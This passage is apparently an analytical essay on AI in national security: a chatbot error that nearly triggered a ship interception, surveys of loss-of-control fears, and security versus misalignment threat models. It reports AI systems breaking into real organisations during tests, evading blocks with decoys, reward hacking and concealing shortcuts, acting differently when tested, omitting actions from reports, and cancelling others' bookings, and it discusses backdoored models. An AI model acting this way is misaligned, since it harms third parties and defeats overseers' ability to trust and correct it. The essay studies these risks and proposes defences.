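Biddle's main subject is a different failure, in which no AI escaped. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported it for CNN on September 18, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military saying that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. American forces prepared to intercept the ship.

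*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the conclusion as a standard intelligence report. Officials called off the operation after examining the underlying evidence more closely.

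All of this rests on four unnamed sources who described the episode to CNN. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and the other two said that aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor the special operations command for the Pacific answered its questions. Four sources are reasonable support for the outline of the story, though they may have heard parts of it from the same people.

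Only one of the four claims that the report "almost started a war". That claim is the hardest to verify, because it depends on what the boarding party would have done after finding no nuclear components and on how Beijing would have reacted. Biddle goes further and suggests that the mistake could have led to human extinction. That would have required several more decisions by two governments, and CNN's sources offer no evidence about any of them.

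#### Trust in a familiar format

In this case a person directed the AI throughout and wanted an accurate answer, so this was neither a rogue system nor misuse in the usual sense. People failed to check the AI's output, and the second use of AI increased the risk of that failure because it made a guess look like ordinary intelligence.

In the earlier example, a committee needed to be more than 80 percent sure of China's guilt before confronting it. Suppose standard intelligence reports of this kind are right 90 percent of the time, and a chatbot's unchecked answers only half the time. An officer would prepare to board if the report came in the standard format, but would wait if its first line named the chatbot. The numbers are invented to illustrate how formatting alone could move someone across the threshold.

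The military games with AI players tested whether models chose violent moves, so they missed escalation that starts with false information from a chatbot. In CNN's account, a chatbot supplied false information, and experienced people responded to it in a fairly normal way. No one has reported that the chatbot recommended any action.

RAND's exercises could not have revealed the problem either. The briefings in Robot Insurgency are true by design, so players have no reason to ask whether an AI wrote them. The Institute for Security and Technology's simulation in Washington came closer, because its teams had to work out how to verify ambiguous intelligence. But those teams knew the intelligence was ambiguous, while the officers preparing to intercept the ship had a report that looked finished.

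If CNN's sources are right, this episode also brought armed people closer to a fight than any of the escaped models did. It was easier to stop, though, because boarding a ship takes preparation and somebody used that time to check. Schuler reports that the US military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information, so the next check may depend just as much on whether one official is curious enough to make it.

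### How the exercises' findings hold up

The incidents support the European officials' complaint that governments depend on what developers choose to tell them. The ministers in the FlowGPT sessions worried that a developer's assessment might be biased, but in Australia there was no assessment at all for almost three months. The public inbox also makes CISA's modest finding about whom to call seem more important, because OpenAI and the Australian government evidently did not have a contact list that worked.

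Attribution was also hard in the 2026 incidents, as the exercises had found. Players had wanted better technical means of tracing an attack, but the developers' own records turned out to matter more.

Robot Insurgency opens with an unmistakable attack, which looks less realistic now because Hugging Face is the only affected organization known to have noticed a break-in without help. The scenario's agents were also silent and their aims unknown, whereas developers in the 2026 incidents could explain what their models were trying to do. They had assigned the task, and they could read some of the models' written reasoning. A more capable system might leave less to read, so the players' worry could still prove justified.

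The companies' reactions offer some evidence against the results of the race games. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found signs of trouble, and OpenAI tightened its controls and acknowledged that this slowed its research. In 43 games of Intelligence Rising, no team delayed its final deployment over an imminent safety concern. But a company loses much less by suspending some tests than by withholding a product while a rival catches up, and neither company had to make that second choice here.

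Most of what the players in Robot Insurgency discussed in turn two remains untested. In the 2026 incidents, no agents took over factories or corrupted the government's communications, so nobody needed a national off switch or a counterattack. Nobody needed Beijing's help either. Hugging Face used a Chinese model but could download it without asking anyone in China.

The incidents show even less about shutdown. Hugging Face described an attacker that moved its control system between public services and produced decoy activity. Both tactics would make the attacker harder for a victim to block, but neither shows how the models would have responded to a shutdown order from OpenAI. In most of the other cases, staff found the activity in records long after the runs had finished. The closest to a real trial was at AISI, which ended its tests and regained control within about an hour. But its agents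 were trying to solve a security challenge and had no evident reason to keep running once the challenge was over.

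## What surveys say practitioners and researchers fear

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), published in September, reports an Institute for Security and Technology survey of 111 national security practitioners. The survey closed on July 15, 2026, two days after Hugging Face's staff stopped their intruder and six days before OpenAI's disclosure. The answers therefore reflect what people in the field believed before either company had made the incident public.

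People often assume that security practitioners fear misuse of AI, while the researchers who build AI fear losing control of it. The survey is the best available test of the claim about practitioners. Several surveys of AI researchers and forecasters provide evidence on the claim about researchers, although their questions differ.

### Who answered

The institute sent 350 invitations through its professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. The questionnaire had more than 70 questions, and respondents could receive $150 for completing it. Most filled it in online between April 30 and July 15, and 16 answered in an interview. All were based in the United States, and 87 percent, or about 97 people, were serving or had served in the US government, with a median of ten years' service. The four runs of Robot Insurgency included 17 current or former officials in total. But survey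 respondents, unlike players, did not have to defend their answers to colleagues who disagreed.

Of the officials surveyed, 93 percent had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85 percent worked on AI's risks and opportunities as part of their jobs. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that their sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. Two-thirds of the people they invited did not complete the survey, and they may well have been less interested in AI. A random sample of national security staff would probably have given lower estimates of exotic dangers.

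The Future of Life Institute funded the survey and was a partner in it. This nonprofit has called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The Institute for Security and Technology's project page, *AI Risk Barometer*, lists a catastrophic loss-of-control scenario among the topics planned from the start. The institute says its supporters do not determine its conclusions, but they could still have influenced the choice of questions, as could RAND's donors. Two of the four authors work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, and their involvement is some protection against slanted questions.

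### Misuse comes first on one list

Respondents ranked the three greatest threats from AI to US national security. Four of the figures below come from the report, and the last comes from a press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026).

| Threat | Ranked in the top three by |
|---|---|
| Adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons | 72% |
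| Automated disinformation and narrative manipulation | 51% |
| Cybersecurity vulnerabilities in AI systems | 39% |
| Humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems | 39% |
| AI's power to infer sensitive information | 6% |

The lead for misuse is large, and the sample's bias makes it more convincing, because people who work on AI policy have heard more about rogue systems than most officials have and still put human adversaries first.

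The table is much less informative about loss of control. If every respondent chose three threats, the shares for all the options would add up to 300 percent. These five add up to 207, so the remaining choices must have gone to options that each scored below 39 percent. None of the five describes an AI system that acts against its operators, as the agents in Robot Insurgency do. "Ceding agency" is something people do, for example by letting software make more and more decisions until nobody remembers how to make them. Some of the 39 percent who chose it may fear a rogue AI, but the figure doesn't show how many.

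The wording also favors the misuse option, which covers both biological and cyber weapons and so combines votes that a longer list would have split. All respondents saw the options in the same order, which can favor those near the top.

The ranking changes when respondents were asked about bringing AI into America's own military. They worried most that it would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders can handle, and 62 percent put this in their top three. Lethal systems that act without human authorization came second, ahead of an adversary's AI eroding American superiority. The 42 people who answered an optional section on nuclear weapons worried most about wrong AI recommendations and about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. Each was a top-three concern for 62 percent of them.

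The same group ranks enemies first when it thinks about AI in general, but human command or machine error first when it thinks about AI in its own forces. The military wargames and CNN's account of the Chinese ship involved the same dangers. Practitioners clearly worry about control, but the rankings don't show how many worry about a system that resists it.

### Forecasts of lost control

The institute also asked respondents to estimate the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. The median estimate was 33 percent, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 15 to 75 percent. Of all respondents, 87 percent put the probability at 10 percent or higher.

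Some of the publicity misreported this result. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release says that 33 percent of respondents expected the scenario to occur, but 33 percent was the median probability that respondents gave it. According to Mauro (2026), *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, the lead author went further at the launch event and called respondents "very confident" that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. A respondent who puts the chance at one in three thinks the event probably will not happen.

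Respondents disagreed about whether reliable warning signs would precede an AI with human-level abilities in all domains, with 39 percent confident and 39 percent skeptical. Only 5 percent were very confident.

Respondents also had little confidence that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace, but this evidence comes from the 42 people who answered the optional cybersecurity section.

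| Confidence that operators could regain control | Share of the 42 |
|---|---|
| Highly confident | 0% |
| Somewhat confident | 28% |
| "Depends entirely on implementation" | 48% |
| Not confident, or it may be impossible | 26% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent because of rounding. In their summary, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues present the result as the view of respondents in general, although more than half the sample did not answer the question. The most popular answer is also the most sensible, since it matters a great deal whether the system runs in one company's data center or on machines around the world.

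When all respondents rated ways of reducing catastrophic risk, international coordination came last, well behind testing and technical safeguards. The players in Robot Insurgency, by contrast, wanted a back channel to China in every run. The two groups may not disagree, since the players faced agents that had already spread across borders, while the survey asked about reducing risk in general, which a government can do more about on its own.

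### Catastrophe and its acceptable odds

The institute defined a catastrophe as an event caused by AI that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. About 26 percent of respondents gave this a probability of at least 10 percent, and 40 percent gave it at least 5 percent. According to the report, most of the others chose between 1 and 5 percent. A majority thought there was less than a 1 percent chance that AI would drive humanity to extinction within 50 years.

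Respondents then named the chance of catastrophe at which pursuing AI leadership would become unacceptable, despite its economic and strategic benefits. About 35 percent set the limit below 1 percent, and 26 percent set it at 5 percent or higher, including 12 percent who would tolerate a chance of 20 percent or more. About a quarter were too uncertain to name a limit.

The survey's most striking headline, that 61 percent of respondents rated the risk at or above their own limit, comes from comparing these two sets of answers. Only 56 people gave concrete answers to both questions, so the full comparison is shown below.

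| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | People | Share of the 56 |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% |

The 61 percent is 34 of 56 people, or about three in ten of the whole sample. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write in their summary that most respondents believe the risk already exceeds their limit, but fewer than half of the 56 put the risk in a higher range than their limit. Nine others chose the same range for both, so their exact estimates could be above or below their limits. Even if the 56 were a random sample, the margin of error on 61 percent would be about 13 points either way, so the true share could be below half.

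On a more modest reading, twenty-five people who work on national security, most of them probably current or former officials, think their country is accepting a risk of mass death that it shouldn't. They might be wrong about the risk, but their position is coherent. It would be worth knowing whether they say the same thing at work.

Half the sample is missing from the comparison of limits with risk estimates. About a quarter of respondents named no limit, so roughly another quarter must have given no concrete estimate of the risk of catastrophe. If the published shares include people who gave no estimate, the typical estimate among those who did could be close to 5 percent.

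### One chance in three of what?

Respondents saw a substantial chance of AI escaping human control by about 2036, and a much smaller chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, even though the second forecast covers some 14 more years. Let $L$ be AI operating outside human control within ten years and $C$ be the catastrophe. Since a catastrophe can also happen without $L$,

$$P(C \mid L) \le \frac{P(C)}{P(L)}.$$

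For someone who gives 33 percent for $L$ and 5 percent for $C$, the right-hand side is about 15 percent. That person must believe that at least 85 percent of losses of control would not kill 10 million people by 2050. The true share should be higher, because $C$ also includes catastrophes caused by misuse, such as terrorists using AI to start a pandemic, and misuse is what these respondents fear most.

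Medians can mislead here, because the people with high estimates of $L$ might be the same people who gave high estimates of $C$. The published shares rule this out as a full explanation. If 87 percent gave at least 10 percent for $L$ and only 26 percent did so for $C$, then at least 61 percent gave the higher figure for loss of control without giving it for catastrophe. (Some of them may have given no figure for catastrophe at all.)

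The most likely explanation is that many respondents did not take "outside human control" to mean a hostile takeover. The institute did not ask them what they had in mind, so this is an inference from the numbers. If respondents meant the strict end of the Apollo team's scale, a total and permanent loss of control, they were surprisingly unworried about what an AI would do afterward. If they meant the loose end, which covers any system that its operators fail to control for a few days, 33 percent was far too low, because this was already happening with OpenAI's models as the survey closed.

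A slower and less violent loss of control would fit better. In written comments, several respondents described loss of control as the erosion of human oversight rather than a sudden failure. One worried about "not fully understanding what all has been outsourced to AI." A government could reach that point without anyone dying. A bounded loss of control, which people contain after great damage, would also fit if the damage were mainly economic.

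The choice between these readings depends partly on the wording of the question, which neither the institute's report nor its press release prints in full. The report refers to AI that "operates outside human control," while the press release adds "with no way to regain it." If respondents saw the longer wording, they could not have meant an episode that people eventually contain, and a gradual, irreversible handover fits best.

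The estimates may also have been so far apart because respondents understood "loss of control" differently. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that answers clustered at both ends of the range, and they treat this as disagreement about the odds. But two people who agree about what is likely to happen could reasonably answer 75 percent and 15 percent if the first is thinking of neglected oversight and the second of a machine takeover. A follow-up survey could ask for separate probabilities of a deviation, a bounded loss of control and a strict loss of control.

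### What researchers and forecasters say

The closest survey in time is the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026. The panel's experts include AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists. The panel also includes "superforecasters," who have unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports experts' median estimates for an AI-related catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The experts considered two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks.

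| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert saw a 62 percent chance, and the median superforecaster a 70 percent chance, of a much smaller disaster by 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and less often mentioned deliberate weaponization by people. This doesn't necessarily contradict the practitioners' ranking, although it looks like the reverse, because a cyberattack usually has a human attacker, and an accident that kills 50 people may be likely without being a leading threat to national security.

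MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes another recent survey, of 272 experts from universities, governments, companies and AI safety institutes. It used the Delphi method, in which experts typically see a summary of the group's answers and can revise their own. Those surveyed judged that 18 of 24 types of risk each had at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organizations took no new measures.

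That sounds far more alarming than the other forecasts, but the definition of catastrophe is much broader. A million deaths would count, as would $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms. The experts expected the most severe harm from "dangerous capabilities," competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power and false information. MIT Sloan explains that dangerous capabilities could do mass harm through either misuse or misalignment, so the first item on that list doesn't show which of the two the experts fear.

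#### Older surveys of AI researchers

Two larger surveys polled published AI researchers, but both predate 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, surveyed 2,778 researchers. Its *FAQ* reports that the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance of human extinction or something similar from advanced AI on most versions of the question, and 10 percent on one.

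The version with the higher answer was limited to extinction caused by people's inability to control AI, which can't be more likely than extinction from AI for any reason. Different researchers answered the two versions, so chance may explain part of the difference, but the mention of control may also have made extinction easier to imagine. The discrepancy is another reason not to treat the answer to a single question about control as a precise measurement.

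Critics thought the whole survey encouraged gloomy answers. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that the survey's framing promotes the idea of an existential threat. After reading the questions, he declined the invitation to take part. If other skeptics did the same, the results would overrepresent people who accepted the framing, much as the practitioner survey overrepresents people who already work on AI.

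O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked an open question instead. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, they invited almost 100,000 people and analyzed responses from 4,260 who had published AI papers. They asked respondents to write down the one thing about AI that worried them most, and 3,718 did. The team published the results in March 2026 but collected the responses in June and July 2024, when AI agents were far less capable.

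| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The team emphasizes that only about 3 percent put existential risk first. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, a Responsible AI UK article by team members, gives the answer as "Not human extinction." The headline leaves out the slightly larger group that worried about alignment and control. Because one answer could fall into several categories, the last three rows together account for at most 8.4 percent, which is still less than the share for malicious use.

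The 2023 and 2024 results are compatible because a researcher can believe that AI has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity and still worry more about losing a job next year. Estimates of probability and rankings of worry measure different things. Practitioners likewise ranked misuse as the top threat, though their typical estimate of the chance of AI being outside human control was one in three.

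### Which figures can be compared

The surveys can be roughly compared by which worries were most common. The practitioners' 72 percent for misuse and the researchers' 10.6 percent are not directly comparable, because practitioners picked three items from a list and researchers wrote down one worry in their own words. But malicious use comes first in both surveys, and false or manipulative information ranks near the top of both. This is evidence against the idea that security people fear human enemies while AI researchers fear the systems they build. In 2024, at least, most AI researchers did not name misalignment either.

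Forecasts of catastrophe are harder to compare because each survey counted a different event.

| Survey | What counts as a catastrophe | By | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | More than 10 million deaths | 2050 | 40% of respondents gave at least 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | More than a tenth of humanity dies | 2050 | Median of 1% or 5%, depending on AI progress |
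| MIT | A million deaths, $100 billion of damage or comparable harm | 2030 | At least 10% for each of 18 risks |
| AI Impacts | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No single date | Median of 5%, or 10% on one version |

The top two rows are the most useful to compare, because the surveys overlapped in time and share a deadline. The panel's threshold, a tenth of humanity, is more than 800 million people, over 80 times the practitioners' threshold of 10 million. Any event that killed a tenth of humanity would also meet the practitioners' threshold, so the panel's experts would have to give the practitioners' event at least the same probability, and presumably a higher one.

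Whether 1 or 5 percent applies depends on how fast AI progresses. Practitioners' median forecast for human-level AI was 2032, which is closer to the panel's rapid scenario than its slow one. In the rapid scenario, the panel's median expert gave a 5 percent chance of an event that would kill at least 800 million people. The typical practitioner seems to have given a similar or lower chance of a far smaller event. This suggests that the panel's experts would be more worried than practitioners if AI advanced as fast as practitioners expect. But the difference could easily come from the questions, because the experts were asked about a specified future, while practitioners averaged over all the futures they thought possible.

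The two groups do seem to disagree about timing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that their respondents' timelines are close to those of professional forecasters, citing the AI Futures Project and the forecasting site Metaculus. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median of 2050 for AGI among its experts, 18 years after the practitioners' 2032. Much of this gap may be due to different definitions. The practitioners forecast AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. The panel's AI had to outperform nine-tenths of professionals at almost all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labor, and most of the panel had to agree that it existed. The 2050 median is also conditional on this happening before 2100, which the experts gave an 80 percent chance.

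The other surveys have no figure comparable to the practitioners' 33 percent, so they can't show whether practitioners think a loss of control is more or less likely than researchers do. The AI Impacts question on control covered only failures that end in extinction or something nearly as bad. MIT's survey had a category called "loss of human agency and autonomy," but it concerned people who delegate decisions to AI, and the result measured harm rather than the probability that control fails.

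"AI researchers" may be too broad a group to compare with practitioners. In the London survey, about half the respondents agreed that AGI was inevitable. Of those who did, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 percent of those who did not. The larger disagreement may therefore be between the minority of researchers who concentrate on misalignment and almost everyone else, including most other AI researchers.

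## How the two threat models differ

Practitioners and researchers worried about many of the same outcomes, but a ranking of worries doesn't show how people expect the harm to happen. A threat model does, because it sets out assumptions about who or what could cause harm, by what route, and what would stop it. Security practitioners usually start from an enemy, while researchers who study misalignment start from how developers train AI systems. Few people hold either model in its pure form, but the starting point affects what investigators look for after an incident and when they stop looking.

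### Capability and intent

Defense and intelligence analysts traditionally treat a threat as the product of two things:

$$\text{threat} = \text{capability} \times \text{intent}.$$

Multiplying capability by intent means only that a threat requires both. Nobody measures either in real units. Britain has missiles that could destroy Washington, but American planners don't prepare for a British attack, because Britain has no intent to launch one. On this view, AI matters mainly because it gives more capability to people who already have the intent.

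There is a good argument for putting enemies ahead of accidents. If a system fails in one situation out of 10,000, an accident happens only if that situation arises by chance, but an enemy can search for it and deliberately create it at the worst moment.

A machine has no intent in the usual sense, so this model needs a separate category for machines that do harm by themselves. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US policy on autonomy in weapons, defines "failure" as a real or perceived loss of intended function, or a system's inability to perform as intended or designed. About half of the causes it lists involve an enemy, including jamming, decoys, cyberattacks and infiltration of the supply chain. The others include human error, coding errors, malfunctions and unexpected situations on the battlefield.

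This definition is broad enough to include a misaligned system. The directive also requires testers to analyze "unanticipated emergent behavior" and operators to have clear procedures for switching functions off. But these procedures work only if the system doesn't interfere with them. The protections against tampering are meant for outsiders, and the directive's list of causes doesn't include a system that skillfully gets around its own limits, like the drone in Colonel Hamilton's story.

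The directive also allows some risk. Minimizing failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, because a weapon that never fires would be safe but have no use. This is reasonable if testers can estimate how often a weapon will fail, but researchers doubt that they can.

In June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding or shortened testing. Testing is the part of the directive closest to the researchers' concerns, so cutting it would move official policy further from those concerns.

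#### The supplier as a suspect

When a machine misbehaves, people who use the security model also ask whether somebody tampered with it. The Department of Defense's *Vendor Threat Mitigation* (2022) set policy on suppliers that oppose American interests or threaten national security. The fear of tampering became public in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In March 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, worried about "a rogue developer who could poison the model" so that it disobeyed or tricked its military users, according to Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*. In that scenario, the threat comes from a person who uses the AI as a tool.

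In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A court in California had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The rulings don't settle whether Anthropic would sabotage a model, but it is reasonable to fear that a developer could. Whoever controls a model's training could teach it to behave well until it meets a particular trigger, and a buyer might never find the trigger.

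Anthropic had a different worry, Defense One reports. It had not validated its model for compiling target lists, and it didn't know how the military was using the model. The company learned only afterward that planners had used its tools for the January 2026 raid into Venezuela. The military feared that its supplier would be disloyal, whereas Anthropic feared that military users lacked training. Both problems could arise even if the model had no goals of its own, although Michael also mentioned models that "do not follow instructions."

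Other security analysts go further. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms and conflict, warns that an AI agent's actions may not match its user's intentions, and notes that AI safety researchers call this the alignment problem. *The danger of AI in war*, published in The Strategist by an Australian defense think tank, argues that it is more accurate to view AI as an agent than as a tool. The security model can therefore include misalignment, but usually as another source of failure rather than the main danger.

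### Goals that nobody chose

Researchers who worry about misalignment think loss of control could happen without an enemy, a saboteur or a coding error. Developers first train a language model to predict text, and then train it to complete tasks such as programming and hacking. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that this second stage gives the model the goals of succeeding at the task at hand, repeating whatever helped it succeed before, and gaining abilities that make it more successful in general. The model can acquire the last two goals without anyone at the company choosing them or even knowing about them.

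As a simplified example, suppose a model can honestly solve 60 percent of its training tasks. On the rest, it could give up or look for a shortcut, such as the answer key. If it finds a working shortcut 5 percent of the time, looking for one raises its score to 62 percent. If it finds one half the time, its score rises to 80 percent. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so the better a model is at finding shortcuts, the more strongly training reinforces looking for them.

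Developers can penalize the shortcuts they catch. Suppose an undetected shortcut earns one point, giving up earns nothing, and a detected shortcut costs $L$ points. If graders catch a share $d$ of the shortcuts, taking them still pays on average whenever

$$(1-d) - dL > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad d < \frac{1}{1+L}.$$

With a penalty of one point, graders have to catch more than half of the shortcuts before shortcuts lose points on average. A more capable model may be better at hiding what it did, which lowers $d$. Training can then reward concealment as well as cheating. This is the main reason researchers expect the danger to grow with capability even if nobody's intentions get worse. In the security formula, by contrast, more capability without intent still produces no threat.

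However, a more capable model may also understand better what its developers want, and developers can use capable models to catch cheating. Whether $d$ rises or falls therefore depends on who gains more from the extra capability, which the example doesn't show.

#### Why passing a test may not be enough

The two sides also expect different things from testing. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but can't show that it is safe. One reason is that dangerous behavior can be rare. Claude models broke into real organizations in about one in 23,500 of the test runs Anthropic first reviewed. If a system misbehaved at that rate, a tester who ran 3,000 trials would have about an 88 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. More trials would solve this problem unless the system can tell when it is being tested and behaves better then.

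A weapons tester could fairly point out that nobody proves any complex machine safe. Engineers instead test aircraft under realistic conditions, monitor them in service and ground them when something goes wrong. This approach works well when failures are independent of the test, but less well when a system's behavior depends on whether it detects a test.

Researchers disagree about the remedy. Zvi Mowshowitz, who played OpenAI in one of the race games, argues in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that better infrastructure and safeguards won't be enough as models improve. He says developers have to fix the training itself and don't know how. The Apollo team is more willing to work around that ignorance by limiting what a system can reach. *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, an older essay by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, describes both people who unwittingly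 design a dangerous system and "genocidal humans" who build one on purpose.

### Assumption by assumption

| Question | Security model | Research model |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what is dangerous? | A state, criminal, insider or supplier | The AI system, even with a well-meaning owner |
| Does harm require intent? | A threat does, and harm without intent is a failure | No, a badly learned goal is enough |
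| Where does the danger begin? | With an adversary's plans or access | In training, before anyone deploys the system |
| What counts as warning? | Hostile preparations, intrusions, signs of tampering | Cheating, deception or resistance to correction, even in a laboratory |
| What would stop it? | Deterrence, defended networks, trusted suppliers, human control | Better training, monitoring and limits, or not building the system |
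| Who is responsible? | The attacker, and commanders or operators who used the system carelessly | Mainly the developer |

The disagreement about warning is probably the most important in practice. A model that deceives a fictional employer in a laboratory hasn't harmed anybody and isn't working for an enemy, so an intelligence officer has little reason to report it. A researcher sees the same test as evidence about how the model might behave elsewhere. Who is right depends on whether harmless cheating and harmful cheating have the same cause. The July break-in suggests they sometimes do, because the models attacked a real company for a test score.

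The difference in the last row is less clear than the table suggests. Leah Siskind, a security analyst who used to work on AI at the Department of Homeland Security, blames the developer in The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026). She argues that somebody at OpenAI lowered the safety limits, somebody designed the test environment, and somebody provided the tool the agents used to reach the internet. The Fortune article, written from the research side, goes further and argues that prosecutors should consider charging people who build AI systems that could go rogue and kill. The two authors disagree about how well anyone can control these systems, but both hold the companies responsible.

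### One agent and forty copied files

Suppose a government agency gives an AI agent access to a shared drive so it can summarize a budget. The agent delivers a good summary. The next day, the agency learns from a log that the agent also copied 40 personnel files into another folder. The agent had permission to open and copy everything on the drive, but nobody asked it to copy those files.

A security team would first ask who wanted the copied files. It would check whether someone had stolen the user's password, whether a document on the drive contained hidden instructions for the agent, whether the supplier had altered the model, and whether the copies had left the organization's network. A research team would run the same task again on an isolated system, with harmless files, to see whether the agent made copies again. It would then change the instructions, the reward for finishing and the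 apparent chance of detection, and compare the agent's account of its work with the log.

| Finding | Security team's conclusion | Research team's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A document contained hidden instructions | An attack, so find who planted them | An attack, and a model that obeys strangers |
| The summary needed data from the files | Permissions and instructions were unclear | The same, unless the agent knew the files were off limits |
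| Copying recurs with no outside influence | A malfunction to report and repair | A learned habit that other copies may share |
| The agent left the copying out of its report | Possible concealment by an intruder | Possible concealment by the model |

The fixes differ too. If the security team found an intruder, it would change passwords, remove the hidden instructions and look for other victims. If it found a malfunction, it might restrict the agent's access and close the case. The research team would want to know which other agencies were running the same model, because a habit from training would be present in all of them. It would ask the developer to look for the cause and retrain the model, then test whether the habit had disappeared or the model had only learned to hide it.

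Each team could miss what the other is looking for. Researchers who spent a week studying the model's behavior might leave an intruder on the network. If a security team found no intruder, it might leave the same faulty model running in a dozen other agencies. It makes sense to look for an intruder first, because one could still be stealing files, but the investigation shouldn't end if none is found.

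#### A repair that works under both models

The agency can limit the damage without first settling the question of motive. *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) works through a similar case. An AI assistant has 11 pages of handwritten notes from a top secret briefing, and some lines have no classification mark. An analyst cleared only for secret material asks for a summary.

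The assistant should leave out the unmarked lines, suggest a classification for each and ask a qualified person to check. It could instead mark those lines unclassified and include them, which might expose top secret material. Pistillo et al. list ten permissions the assistant might have and remove two, so that it can no longer add marks to the notes or summarize unmarked lines. It can still do everything the correct answer requires.

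This applies least privilege, the old security rule that a person or program should have only the access its job requires. It works whether the assistant is mistaken, misaligned or under an enemy's influence, as long as the system enforces the limits. But the method finds dangerous permissions by studying wrong answers to test questions, so it can miss a route that no question covers.

*AI Alignment*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, gives an everyday example of such a route. A user asked an agent to book gym classes. The agent discovered that the booking software didn't enforce its displayed limits, so it booked further ahead than the rules allowed. When the user asked to be moved up a waiting list, the agent canceled someone else's reservation. A rule against canceling other people's bookings would have helped, but only if someone had anticipated the need for it.

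### AI models as insiders

The copied files look much like an insider threat, which security agencies already handle. An insider threat is harm, deliberate or accidental, by someone with authorized access. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should treat AI models in sensitive work the same way, because the models have authorized access and can take harmful actions that their organizations didn't intend. US insider-threat policy covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly," so nobody has to prove that a model is malicious.

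This is a clever way to join the two threat models because it doesn't depend on intent and security staff don't have to learn a new theory. They already know that a careless employee can do as much damage as a spy. The main obstacle is that most of the American rules refer to "a person" or "personnel," so programs that monitor employees may not cover an AI system doing the same work.

The gap matters more as access grows. According to Pistillo, Stix and their co-authors, the US military now runs AI models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil service has more than 1.3 million users. They want agencies to test models adversarially in the setting where the models will be used, monitor them continuously, and add controls that would prevent harm even if a model tried to cause it and testing and monitoring failed to catch it. They acknowledge that bad behavior in an artificial test doesn't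 mean a model will behave that way in use.

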